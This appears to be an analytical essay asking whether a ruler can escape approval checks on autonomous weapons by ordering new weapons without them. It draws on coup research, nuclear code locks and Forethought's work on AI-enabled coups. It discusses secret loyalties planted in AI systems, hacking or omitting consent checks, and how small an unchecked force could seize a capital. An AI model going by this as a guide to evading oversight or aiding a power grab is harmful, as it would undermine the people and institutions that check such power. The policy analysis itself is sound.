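# Whether a ruler can escape approval checks on autonomous weapons by building new weapons without them

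## Approval checks on weapons and the people they replace

An approval check on a weapon is a technical requirement that one or more named people or bodies consent before the weapon will act. The best-known example is the coded lock on American nuclear weapons, which keeps a warhead inert until someone enters the right number. In recent years, researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) and political power have proposed similar checks for armies of drones and robots. They want to prevent a ruler, meaning the person or small group that commands a state's armed forces, from using those forces unlawfully to gain or keep power. One objection is that a ruler usually has a large say in what the armed forces buy next, and may order weapons without the check.

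### Why rulers have needed soldiers to obey

A coup is an unlawful seizure of state power by soldiers or other insiders who use or threaten force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A self-coup, also called an executive coup or, in Spanish, an *autogolpe*, is an unlawful seizure of further power by a leader already in office. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who wrote the report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, told the podcast host Daniel Filan how self-coups usually unfold. The head of state fills the courts and legislature with loyalists, changes the law to move powers into the executive, and at some point has removed the last check, though observers may disagree about when. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but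 which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

Both kinds of coup need people to carry them out. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed. Few soldiers want to kill their compatriots and nearly all want to end up on the winning side, so each of them watches the others. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, and soldiers who hear no opposition come to expect the coup to succeed. The same logic protects a government whose soldiers expect one another to stay loyal. Davidson thinks American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and assume that their colleagues do too, which makes it very hard for a president to get their active help with a self-coup.

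His examples of that resistance are milder than open mutiny. In Ghana, officers who had taken power met such wide discontent that they handed it back to a more democratic government. He describes soldiers as continuous with the rest of society. In the United States, Donald Trump ran into friction with the military when he sought its help in deterring protests. Such reluctance can be enough to constrain a ruler, because it is hard to plan anything that depends on unreliable troops.

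Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is far from a reliable safeguard, since enough soldiers went along or stood aside in each of those 200-odd successful coups. But it has the unusual strength that nobody has to install it, and no procurement office can order human soldiers without it.

Robots that replaced soldiers would not automatically share this reluctance. They would obey whomever their designers had trained them to obey, and Davidson thinks that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program them to follow the commander in chief. Governments also depend on civil servants and economies on workers, and Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to lose much of their force if AI systems can fill the vacant posts. Forethought's report acknowledges that all of this would require AI good enough to replace a soldier outright, well beyond what existed when the report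 came out in April 2025. Designers could instead train a military robot to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more consistently than a frightened conscript would. Davidson describes the loyalties of an automated army as "up for grabs", which is why people consider building consent requirements into the machines.

### What an approval check adds to an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. This definition stays close to Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons. The directive's 2012 version referred to a "human operator", but the 2023 revision refers only to an "operator". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a critical commentary on the revision, argues that the deletion could let software fill the operator's role. The defence analyst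 Paul Scharre disagrees, arguing that the core of the definition is unchanged. A rule that "an operator" must consent gives little protection if a program can be the operator, so an effective approval check has to name the people or bodies whose consent counts.

Some weapons may already fit the definition. In 2021 a panel of experts told the UN Security Council that weapons used in Libya in 2020, including the Kargu-2 drone, could attack without a data link to an operator.

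Because the definition depends on what happens after activation, it allows a good deal of human control beforehand. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions a weapon's software may take without fresh human input. The permission state of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to strike, might include navigating and tracking but exclude firing. It might shrink when satellite navigation fails and grow again when the signal returns. An approval check keeps some action, such as arming or firing, out of the permission state until particular people have consented.

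Designers still have to settle how many people must agree, whether one consent covers a single shot or a whole campaign, and what the weapon does when nobody answers. The last choice separates approval from supervision, because a weapon with an approval check holds its fire if nobody answers, while a supervised weapon attacks unless an operator overrides it. The American definition of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones.

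Oktenli writes about enemy jamming and does not discuss rulers, but one of his rules would also constrain them. He wants a permission to lapse if the software version, the target track or the sensor picture changes before the weapon acts. Under that rule, a ruler could not get one program approved and then quietly load another onto the same machine.

### The permissive action link

By the early 1960s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) allies, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots flew. A history of the locks on a Columbia University website reproduces an account of American inspectors' visits to airfields in Germany and Turkey. They found a loaded aircraft ready to take off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the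 sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and one inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to fitting a "permissive link", later called a permissive action link, to every nuclear weapon that NATO commands held then or later, for both American and allied forces.

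Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out in an attached memo what such a lock might be for, in rising order of difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
- making the weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

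He thought the government had already at least partly met the aim of stopping a deranged individual. He expected the locks then available to deter unauthorised use by the troops holding the weapons. Protecting against seizure would need more development, so that a weapon would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

The device blocks arming until someone enters a code. The earliest versions were three-digit combination locks. Later ones had four digits and allowed two people to hold half the number each, and the most recent type in the Columbia account takes a twelve-digit code. In the later models, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock disables the weapon until the factory reassembles it. By 1987 specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a weapon without the code, though an admiral had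 earlier claimed only that the locks reduce the probability of an unauthorised detonation.

Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code. A headquarters could keep it and transmit it with the order to fire. It could also give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the lock. The organisation that uses the lock therefore decides who can supply the code it requires.

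In the United States, the code lock on nuclear weapons, called a permissive action link, gives neither Congress nor a court a say in their use. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's "sole authority" over nuclear use to a National Security Council policy of 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no one's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. The codes he carries on a card only prove to the Pentagon that he is the president. Officers are bound to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and an amended order more often than to a refusal. The permissive action link shows that engineers can build a weapon that stays inert without a code, even in the hands of a skilled thief, but it was never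 meant to restrain the president.

The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's approval so that the country can respond quickly to an attack. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Some members of Congress and outside analysts reply that a president who is not under attack could take the time to consult Congress before using nuclear weapons. Anyone who proposes approval checks for fast-moving robotic forces will face the same argument about speed, because checks that restrain a ruler at home could also delay the forces enough to lose a battle abroad.

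The locks also spread slowly and unevenly. Wiesner's memo gave August 1964 as the end date for installation in the European theatre. In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, the American secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller battlefield weapons had no locks, and full deployment took two more years. Most naval weapons never got them, because no foreigners had custody of those weapons and radio contact with submarines was difficult. Submarines rely instead on a procedure that involves several keys and most of the crew. The first programme also had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile too small to fit easily with a lock. None of these gaps came from a ruler trying to escape control. Wiesner seems to have foreseen the problem, because he urged the government to develop an electronic lock for the circuitry of "all future weapons", so that the option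 of locking them would always exist.

### Forethought's case for distributed control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to restrain the person at the top as well. Their report focuses on three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce, above all a military one, openly obeys a single leader. The second is secret loyalty, where AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. For instance, the head of an AI company might have each generation of systems plant a hidden allegiance in the next, until that allegiance reached military equipment. The third is exclusive access, where only a handful of people can use AI that outclasses everyone else's in weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. These factors reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to a superb AI adviser, for example, could ask it how to get loyal robots into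 the army.

From these factors they derive four ways to take power with military AI. A *flawed command structure* lets one person order the state's own machines to carry out a coup. *Secret loyalties* let a developer or another hidden master do the same from outside the chain of command. *Hacking* lets someone with far better cyber tools disable some military systems and seize others. In a *rapid, secret build-out*, someone uses AI to design and manufacture a new force without the many human workers whose presence would normally reveal the project.

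The report recommends distributing control of military AI so that no individual can direct enough of it to stage a coup. One design keeps the existing hierarchy, with junior officers each commanding a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general can move a large force only through human subordinates who might refuse. The other lets large groups of weapons act together, but an order takes effect only after several people approve it. Bigger changes of objective could need more approvals, and a court might have the power to veto unlawful orders. The report also recommends training the systems to refuse illegal orders, buying them from several suppliers, and fitting a remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

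The report warns that approvers hold power too, and that AI systems trained to defer completely to a committee on what the law means could let the committee stage a coup. It also concedes a real risk that a powerful leader would strip away many of the safeguards. It responds that other powerful people would resist losing their influence, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only if they get an easy chance. If that is right, a check can prevent many coups even though a determined ruler could defeat it. The report offers no data on how many would-be usurpers are opportunists.

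In its table of proposed rules, Forethought pairs distributed control with only one of the four routes, the flawed command structure. That seems correct, because a developer who has planted a secret loyalty could make the approval step a sham, and a good enough hacker might get past it. The build-out is an even harder case, because it is the only route that does not require the state to have already deployed military AI. Forethought gives the example of a head of state who abuses procurement procedures to assemble a personal guard, and it proposes a separate rule on oversight of weapons development to address that danger.

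Suppose every autonomous weapon a country owns has a sound approval check that requires the consent of the defence minister, a senior general and a judge. The ruler cannot use those weapons alone but can still order new ones, which might be built without the check.

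## The argument, premise by premise

The omission argument holds that an approval check lasts only until the ruler has a replacement weapon without one. For a ruler who needs a minister, a general and a judge to agree before anything fires, it has five premises:

1. An approval check binds only the weapon that contains it.
2. The ruler can obtain another weapon.
3. Nothing forces the new weapon to carry the check.
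4. The new weapons amount to a sufficient force, meaning the smallest unchecked force that gives the ruler what the check was there to deny.
5. Nobody stops the ruler before that force is ready.

### What each premise assumes

The premise that a check restricts only its own weapon is almost obviously true of code locks, since a lock on one warhead has no effect on the next one built. The premise is weaker when the check sits outside the weapon. If every drone in a country has to log in to one command network and get human approval through it before attacking, a new drone with no lock of its own still needs approval as long as it uses the network.

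A check can also depend on a supplier staying involved. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) describes a contract that lets an AI company run its own safety software around its models and keep its own engineers on site. Its author, who writes as one of the suppliers, thinks it is too soon to know whether this will be enough. A customer cannot quietly leave out that kind of check while using the company's models, but it can switch to another company.

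Whether the ruler can obtain another weapon depends on money, factories, parts and people. Each may involve a veto holder, meaning anyone whose cooperation the ruler needs and who can withhold it. The answer will vary greatly between countries.

A law could require the approval check on every autonomous weapon the state buys, including new ones, but a ruler prepared to seize power unlawfully is presumably prepared to break that law too. The law then matters only if someone enforces it, such as an auditor who withholds payment or an officer who rejects the delivery. So the premise that nothing forces the check into the new weapon often depends on whether anyone will stop the ruler in time.

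The new unchecked force may not have to match the existing weapons that still require approval. Davidson told Filan that secret control of 10 per cent of a military's AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. An approval check could itself produce that inaction. If the existing weapons can't fire until several people agree, and the ruler is one of those people or can frighten one of them, those weapons may sit idle while a small unchecked force takes the capital. Designers could let the other approvers use the existing weapons without the ruler's agreement, but those approvers would then have the means to stage a coup themselves.

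### A delay, or worthless?

Without the premise that nobody stops the ruler, the other four still support the weak conclusion that the check restrains the ruler only until the unchecked force is ready. The strong conclusion is that the check is worthless and nobody should bother to install it.

The strong conclusion needs all five premises and two further assumptions. The first is that the delay has no value in itself. A ruler who has to wait two years may lose an election or fall ill, or the crisis that would have served as a pretext may pass. The second is that what holds for one ruler holds for nearly all of them. If the five premises are true of a single determined ruler, the check fails against that ruler but may still work against others. Someone can therefore accept the weak conclusion and still think the check is very valuable. The disagreement is then about how long the delay lasts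 and how many rulers would persist through it.

### Relatives of the argument

A similar argument appears in debates about encryption. When a government wants companies to build police access into their messaging products, critics often object that the requirement binds only people who use those products, because anyone with something serious to hide can install a program from elsewhere. The premise that the target can get a replacement is much safer for encryption than for weapons, since copying a program costs almost nothing and weapons have to be manufactured. On the other hand, the government can prosecute a criminal, while a ruler may control the prosecutors. Even for encryption, the strong conclusion goes too far, because some criminals will use whatever app came with their phone.

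The argument also came up over software in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to lift its limits on what the Pentagon could do with its model, Claude. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) supported the premise that a replacement is available, pointing out that the Pentagon had plenty of other options. Even if every big technology company refused, the department had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

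Some of Anthropic's critics went further. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, they argue that the state will inevitably crush any company that sets conditions on the use of something as powerful as AI, so Anthropic was naive to try. Wiblin disagrees. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* also gives a reason to doubt this claim. The government might have compelled the company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry. The author thinks the Pentagon was reluctant because doing so would look authoritarian, bring bad publicity and make Congress question the act's legitimacy. This is a guess about officials' motives, but it suggests that political consequences can deter the government, so the outcome may not be inevitable.

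An article in the legal publication Lawfare discusses a related but more general argument about presidents, Alan Rozenshtein's claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". He worries that AI could remove practical limits, such as one person's inability to supervise 400 agencies. An approval check tries to turn a legal limit into a practical one, because the ruler cannot fire the weapon without other people. The omission argument is that the ruler needs those people only until weapons without the check are available.

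### Omission and other ways around a check

A ruler could also order technicians to remove the check from weapons the state already owns. Engineers can make this difficult, as they did with the later American nuclear locks, but that does not stop the ruler from building new weapons without the check.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried both omission and removal with AI models. According to Reason (2026), he told the department in a January memo to use only models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which is omission. In February he tried removal, pledging to cut ties with Anthropic unless it removed all safeguards from Claude by the end of the week. Removal needed Anthropic's cooperation, which the company's chief executive refused, while omission needed only a supplier with fewer conditions. Claude's safeguards limited what customers could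 do with the model and were not approval checks, but the two methods differ in the same way for both.

Hacking defeats a check that is still in the weapon, for example by forging the consent. Forethought imagines a president who shares exclusive access to the best cyber tools with a few senior officials. When the legislature opposes him, he breaks into the military's machines and uses them to impose martial law. The danger is greater if AI from a single project designed most of those machines, because they may share weaknesses. Better security directly counters hacking, but it doesn't stop a ruler from building weapons without the check.

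The state could also repeal the rule that requires the check. Repeal would mostly prepare for omission, since existing weapons would keep their locks but the state could lawfully buy new ones without them. An executive can revise its own rules quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The stated purpose was to make AI respect operational authorities and the chain of command, which does not weaken any check. But a rule protects a check poorly if one department can rewrite it in 90 days. Forethought observes that laws are harder to establish than a company's internal policies and harder to remove.

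Finally, the ruler could avoid the check by going back to human troops, but this would bring back the soldiers' reluctance that automation would have removed. The ruler would then be no better off than before automation, which is an acceptable result for an approval check.

### Time to build and time to stop

Whether opponents can stop the ruler depends on three lengths of time, as well as on the size of a sufficient force. The build time, B, runs from the decision to build an unchecked force until the ruler can use it. The detection time, D, runs from the same decision until someone able to object learns of it. The response time, R, is how long opponents then need to stop the programme or remove the ruler. Opponents succeed at D + R and the force is ready at B, so the check still protects when

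D + R < B.

Without a check, B would be zero, because the ruler could use the existing weapons at once. The check raises B to the time it takes to build replacements. The size of the force the ruler needs affects both sides of the inequality, because a small force takes less time to build and fewer people are likely to notice it.

Secrecy delays detection, but it usually slows construction too, because a secret project has to use fewer people and sites. Forethought's scenario of a rapid, secret build-out assumes that advanced AI would weaken this trade-off.

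A ruler may not try to keep the new weapons secret. In his interview with Filan, Davidson contrasts the head of an AI company, who could get caught planting a secret loyalty, with a president who is "doing everything in plain sight" and claims a legitimate reason for each step. Opponents would then know about the new drones from the day they were announced, but they might still need a long time to agree that the missing check is a threat, since the president can say that waiting for approval would lose battles. The response time has to include that debate. An established check helps opponents because they can point to its absence from the new weapons. If the country's weapons never had checks, buying more of the same would attract less attention.

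The response time also depends on who has to act first. Forethought notes, in a passage about companies fending off regulators, that blocking or delaying political action is often much easier than starting it. If the ruler needs the legislature to approve new money, opponents only have to block the vote. If the money is already available, they have to start a lawsuit or an inquiry, which the ruler can then delay.

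Factories that exist before a ruler decides to build weapons without approval checks can shorten the build time. A state that already makes autonomous weapons with a check might only have to leave out one component or load different software on the same production line. A factory for general-purpose drones could need few changes to make weapons, which is why Forethought would judge factories by what they could produce, not by their intended function.

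### Four imagined rulers

If a ruler's arms industry builds whatever he orders, no supplier will insist on the approval check, and the weapons can be built quickly because the factories are already running. Whether he succeeds then depends on whether someone outside the industry notices and acts. Davidson thinks the leaders of states that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, could quite plausibly push through the deployment of loyal AI systems, and he says that avoiding this sometimes feels "a bit hopeless". He does suggest encouraging others who still hold some power there to act before this happens.

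An approval check would do almost nothing to stop a ruler whose arms industry obeys him completely, but such a ruler would probably never have allowed the check in the first place. A check exists only where someone once had the power to insist on it, and the same people or institutions may still be there when the ruler tries to build weapons without it. A genuine approval check and a wholly obedient arms industry are therefore less likely to exist together than the omission argument suggests.

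A ruler who imports every weapon cannot dismiss the foreign veto holders. Foreign suppliers or their governments could require a check in every weapon they export. When Filan raised the idea of refusing to sell AI to countries at high risk of a coup, Davidson replied that suppliers might also sell systems with guardrails against one. He worried that a refusal is "just a delaying tactic", since China will in time develop its own powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that want it. The weak conclusion therefore applies to trade between states too. An importer may be stuck with the check for years if only one country makes a suitable weapon, but can easily avoid it if several sellers compete. The importer also has a legitimate reason to avoid the check, because a foreign approver could disarm the country in the middle of a war.

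If the ruler's only capable weapons designer is an AI system that refuses to leave the check out, the ruler cannot obtain an unchecked weapon while the refusal holds. But the refusal is a restriction inside a product, so the omission argument applies to it too, and the ruler can look for an AI system that does not refuse. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already have access to "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails. Open-weight models are another possible source, though perhaps not a permanent one. A speaker in the AI newsletter Interconnects called them "the insurance policy" in a fight that would last decades, but warned against relying on Google, Meta or Chinese companies to keep releasing them out of goodwill. The ruler in this example has no substitute and would have to train one or alter the existing system, which would add to the build time and involve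 new people who could object.

The check is most useful against a president with a year left in office. If the new weapons take longer than a year to build, her opponents only have to wait for the handover, which she could block only with a force she does not yet have. She would do better to try hacking the existing weapons or winning over one of the approvers. If she placed the order early in her term, however, the new weapons could be ready before she leaves. If they are only half-finished by then, a successor who lets the programme continue will receive an unchecked force without having decided to build one.

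### Rulers who wait for an easy chance

Forethought concedes that a leader could remove many safeguards, but it argues that removing some of them takes more than one party. For example, a government cannot change the terms of service for AI it buys unless the seller agrees. Even where a leader could formally act alone, a coalition might be strong enough to stop them. Forethought adds that a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that reduces productivity only slightly.

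This reply works better against a ruler who removes checks from existing weapons than against one who leaves them out of new weapons. A government that cannot change one company's terms can sign with a company whose terms are looser, as Hegseth in effect told the Pentagon to do in his January memo. Shared decision-making is a better protection if it covers purchases. If the minister, the general and the judge approve only the firing of weapons, they have no say when the ruler orders new weapons that can fire without their approval.

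Early agreement could also shorten the response time in the inequality. Davidson hopes that people in many parts of society, especially in the institutions that check the executive, will come to agree that military systems should not all report to one person. A head of state who wanted a coup would then face "more of an uphill struggle". Opponents who already agreed that a missing check is a warning sign would not need to debate the point after the weapons are ordered.

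Forethought challenges the strong conclusion by arguing that many would-be usurpers are opportunists. In its example, a leader who might otherwise never have started a coup first considers one after an AI adviser without guardrails points out that seizing power would best serve his goals. The adviser then supplies a plan that gives him plausible deniability.

If autonomous weapons have no approval checks, an opportunistic ruler could try to seize power with one order during a crisis. If they do have checks, he has to decide well in advance to become a usurper, then spend the money and involve other people in building new weapons, without knowing how long the work will take or how soon anyone will react. Some rulers who would give the order in the heat of a crisis would not do all that.

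Some of the evidence about self-coups points the other way. In Venezuela, Davidson's own main example, opponents jailed the leader for a time, but he later won election and became an autocrat. Someone that persistent might well wait for a replacement force. But gradual self-coups may also consist of many small opportunities, each of which a safeguard could have blocked, and the Venezuelan case does not settle which description is more accurate.

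Another weakness of the opportunist reply is that the person who leaves out the check need not be the one who benefits. A government that fears an attack may buy unchecked weapons in a hurry and for honest reasons, and Forethought itself expects crises to lead to rushed deployments with too few safeguards. An opportunist who takes office five years later will then have an easy chance to seize power. So the check can stop opportunists only if people who aren't seeking power keep it in place through many ordinary purchasing decisions. It will also stop fewer opportunists if a sufficient force is small and cheap, because building one then takes less planning and nerve.

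## How small an unchecked force could be enough

How large a force a ruler needs depends on what it has to do. A few dozen armed people have sometimes taken over a capital. Whether the rest of the armed forces reverse the takeover depends less on numbers than on what those other soldiers expect to happen. Holding a hostile country for years can take hundreds of thousands of people. A sitting ruler can skip some early steps, such as seizing the presidential palace, but he may still have to close the legislature, arrest judges and silence broadcasters.

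### Taking the capital

The strategist Edward Luttwak explained in *Coup d'État* (1968) why plotters can succeed with so few people. They work from inside the state, using a small but critical part of it to cut the government off from the rest. They only have to neutralise the units that could intervene before the new government is established, rather than defeat the whole army.

Forethought claims that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, units of several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In a footnote, it cites three much smaller cases from a book by political scientist Erica De Bruin. A force of 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

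The Gabonese case is weaker evidence than it looks. In February 1964 (the footnote gives 1963), 150 soldiers were enough to capture President M'Ba, but they could not keep out the French troops who restored him within days. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, so by their standard this one failed.

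The other two coups did remove a government for good, but both countries had seen coups before. Soglo had seized power two years before the paratroopers overthrew him. Jerry Rawlings, who led the Ghanaian coup of 1981, had already headed a military government in 1979, so the army knew who was leading the ten soldiers. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, an army that has staged one coup is much more likely to attempt another, partly because soldiers and some civilians come to see coups as an acceptable way to do politics. In a country without that history, soldiers who hear that 60 men hold the palace may well expect the coup to fail.

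A list of successful small coups also leaves out the small forces that failed. Scholars seldom study failed coups, as a reviewer of Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* complained in War on the Rocks. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz count 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 (48 per cent) succeeded. In the five other datasets they compare, the success rate ranges from 40 to 51 per cent.

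Even these rates are hard to apply to a new case. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act only when their prospects justify the risk of hanging. If so, a success rate near one half reflects the odds plotters will accept and does not measure the strength of the governments they attack. On that view, Soglo's opponents sent 60 men on a day when 60 looked like enough. A ruler can also choose his moment, but he cannot tell from their success how many weapons he would need on a different day.

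The datasets also leave out power grabs by sitting leaders. Albrecht and his co-authors count only attempts by military officers to replace a leader, so a president who sends drones against his own legislature would not appear. They found that coups led by officers from the political elite succeed much more often than coups led by officers outside it. A head of state ranks above all of those officers and can pass off his early moves as ordinary government, so he probably needs less force to begin than they did.

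### Keeping other forces out

Singh describes a coup as a coordination game in which soldiers guess which side the others will join. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with the more familiar views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins. If Singh is right, a tiny force can win by convincing other soldiers that its victory is certain.

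In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz reports that coups are rarely bloody because, as Singh's interviewees told him, officers are unwilling to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause. Some coups require no threats in the street. The Thai army used no tanks in 2014, and in 2007 the Turkish army staged what became known as an "e-coup" by posting a commentary on its website. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* opens with De Bruin's point that plotters who have coordinated well enough in advance can succeed "without visible movements of troops at all".

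Davidson told Filan that if two thirds of an army know that they all support the government, the other third cannot stage a coup, because it is outgunned. But he said a tenth might still win if the rest do not know where their colleagues stand because it is dangerous to ask.

Some coups fail even though the plotters control the news. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a newspaper, but still lost. In Ghana in 1967, plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but mid-level officers loyal to the government then arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz thinks the Ghana case counts against Singh, since loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed although every high-ranking officer supported it. A small force can therefore lose to a few armed people who act without waiting to see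 what everyone else does.

Weapons without human crews would change this game, and not always in the ruler's favour. Sixty paratroopers in the palace suggest to other soldiers that more of the army might be on their side, while 60 drones that obey the president are no evidence of wider support. Officers may also be more willing to fire on machines than on fellow soldiers, and if they have machines of their own, they can resist without risking their subordinates' lives. The outcome would then depend more on firepower, which would put a small force at a disadvantage. But the president's drones would not lose their nerve or change sides when the coup began to go badly.

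Capozza's model is more favourable to the ruler. It bases an actor's weight in a coup on arms, command and proximity, and extra numbers add nothing. A handful of armed machines next to the defence minister could then matter more than a large army 300 kilometres away. The model is theoretical and describes human elites, and nobody has tested it on a coup with autonomous weapons.

Research on coups also suggests that a modest force can do much to protect a ruler. In a 1999 article on "coup-proofing" in the Middle East, James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation described how rulers build a second military loyal to themselves. That force only has to beat whatever disloyal troops can reach the capital's critical points, not match the whole regular army. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters are more likely to succeed if they capture the leader, and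 that a presidential guard makes capture less likely. A small unchecked force could serve as such a guard.

De Bruin used data from many countries and 16 case studies to study counterbalancing, the strategy of building a force to rival the regular military. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she concludes that it makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist and not because plotters find it harder to coordinate. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she adds that the regular military's resentment of the rival force can provoke new coup attempts. So a ruler who buys a private drone force may turn officers against him before the force is ready to protect him.

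### Holding the country

Planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers and police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants to hold contested territory. Quinlivan helped popularise the figure in the 1990s, drawing on campaigns such as the British ones in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio, a city of two million needs 40,000 soldiers and police, and a country of 50 million needs a million. About 500 soldiers brought down Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966. In a city of two million, that would be one soldier for every 4,000 residents.

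The ratio is a rough guide from a small number of campaigns in places where many residents were fighting or hiding fighters. Peaceful cities manage with a few police officers per 1,000 residents. New rulers also seldom have to supply the whole force themselves. Davidson told Filan that once the rest of society believes the military supports a new regime, most people have an incentive to work within it. An unchecked force big enough to control the capital might therefore be enough to control the whole country, as long as the existing police and civil servants accept the new regime. If they refuse, the ruler needs either far more people or machines that can do their work.

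Machines could lower the ratio because they do not sleep. Guarding a post day and night takes at least three people on eight-hour shifts, and more to cover illness and leave, while Forethought expects AI workers to run around the clock. Its report cites an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to operate in early 2025 and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production. Forethought also acknowledges that robots will need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

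Better surveillance could help the ruler too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose influence to AI, argues that more accurate surveillance and more capable autonomous units could reduce the power police and soldiers have over a government and make effective protest harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could suppress uprisings with a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots. Both papers discuss what such systems might do, and neither gives a case in which machines controlled a population.

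The closest precedent is discouraging for a would-be dictator. The United States flew armed drones over Afghanistan for most of two decades, for part of that time alongside tens of thousands of troops, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Those drones had human operators and could not search a house, question a witness or make an arrest, which is much of what the soldiers in the ratio do. A dictator who cared less than an American commander about killing bystanders might rely on terror instead, but in Capozza's model terror protects a regime only if it is selective, and indiscriminate terror topples it. A ruler can only be selective if he knows who his opponents are, so surveillance may matter more than the number of weapons. Much of the information still comes from people who talk to the police.

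### Cheap drones against expensive aircraft

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 was a real-world test of a small, cheap force against an expensive one. Its security service smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them close to the bases, one of which was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged only that aircraft had caught fire at two bases, and claimed to have repelled the other attacks. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Independent analysts using satellite images could confirm roughly a dozen destroyed or damaged.

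Even the lower estimates are impressive, since some of the aircraft were bombers that Russia no longer makes and each drone cost a tiny fraction of one bomber. But the drones had easy targets, large aircraft parked in the open on bases where no one expected an attack from nearby. They took no territory, and Russia went on bombing Ukraine. The operation also took more than a year and a half to prepare, according to President Zelensky. Since human pilots flew the drones remotely, the strike is evidence about cheap weapons and surprise, not about autonomy.

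A ruler could use a similar attack against his own country's checked arsenal, which might be in hangars when his coup begins. But his opponents could do the same to him, because people who do not command an army can also get cheap drones, and a small unchecked force would be as vulnerable on the ground as the bombers were. If the checked weapons need the ruler's consent, he could keep them out of the fight more easily by refusing it.

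### When the check blocks the defence

If a ruler is one of the people who must approve the use of the army's weapons, he can keep them idle by refusing consent or not answering while his own small, unchecked force surrounds the legislature.

Forethought also notes that, with military AI in general, a flawed command structure might let a head of state block intervention even if it does not let him take control of the machines. An approval check that names the ruler as an approver has this flaw, because it keeps him from attacking with the arsenal but lets him stop anyone else from defending with it.

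The ruler's new weapons need to beat only what can act without approval, such as police officers, bodyguards, human soldiers and armed civilians, rather than the whole army. The more completely a country replaces its soldiers with checked weapons, the fewer unchecked weapons the ruler needs. If the army were fully automated and all its weapons required approval, a few hundred unchecked machines might face almost no armed opposition.

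The check is still much better than nothing, because without it the ruler could send the whole automated army. But it offers less protection than an army of people, because human soldiers can decide to resist an unlawful order as well as refuse it, and the check only does the job of refusing. The Ghanaian officers who arrested the plotters in 1967, for example, did not need a code from the head of state to act.

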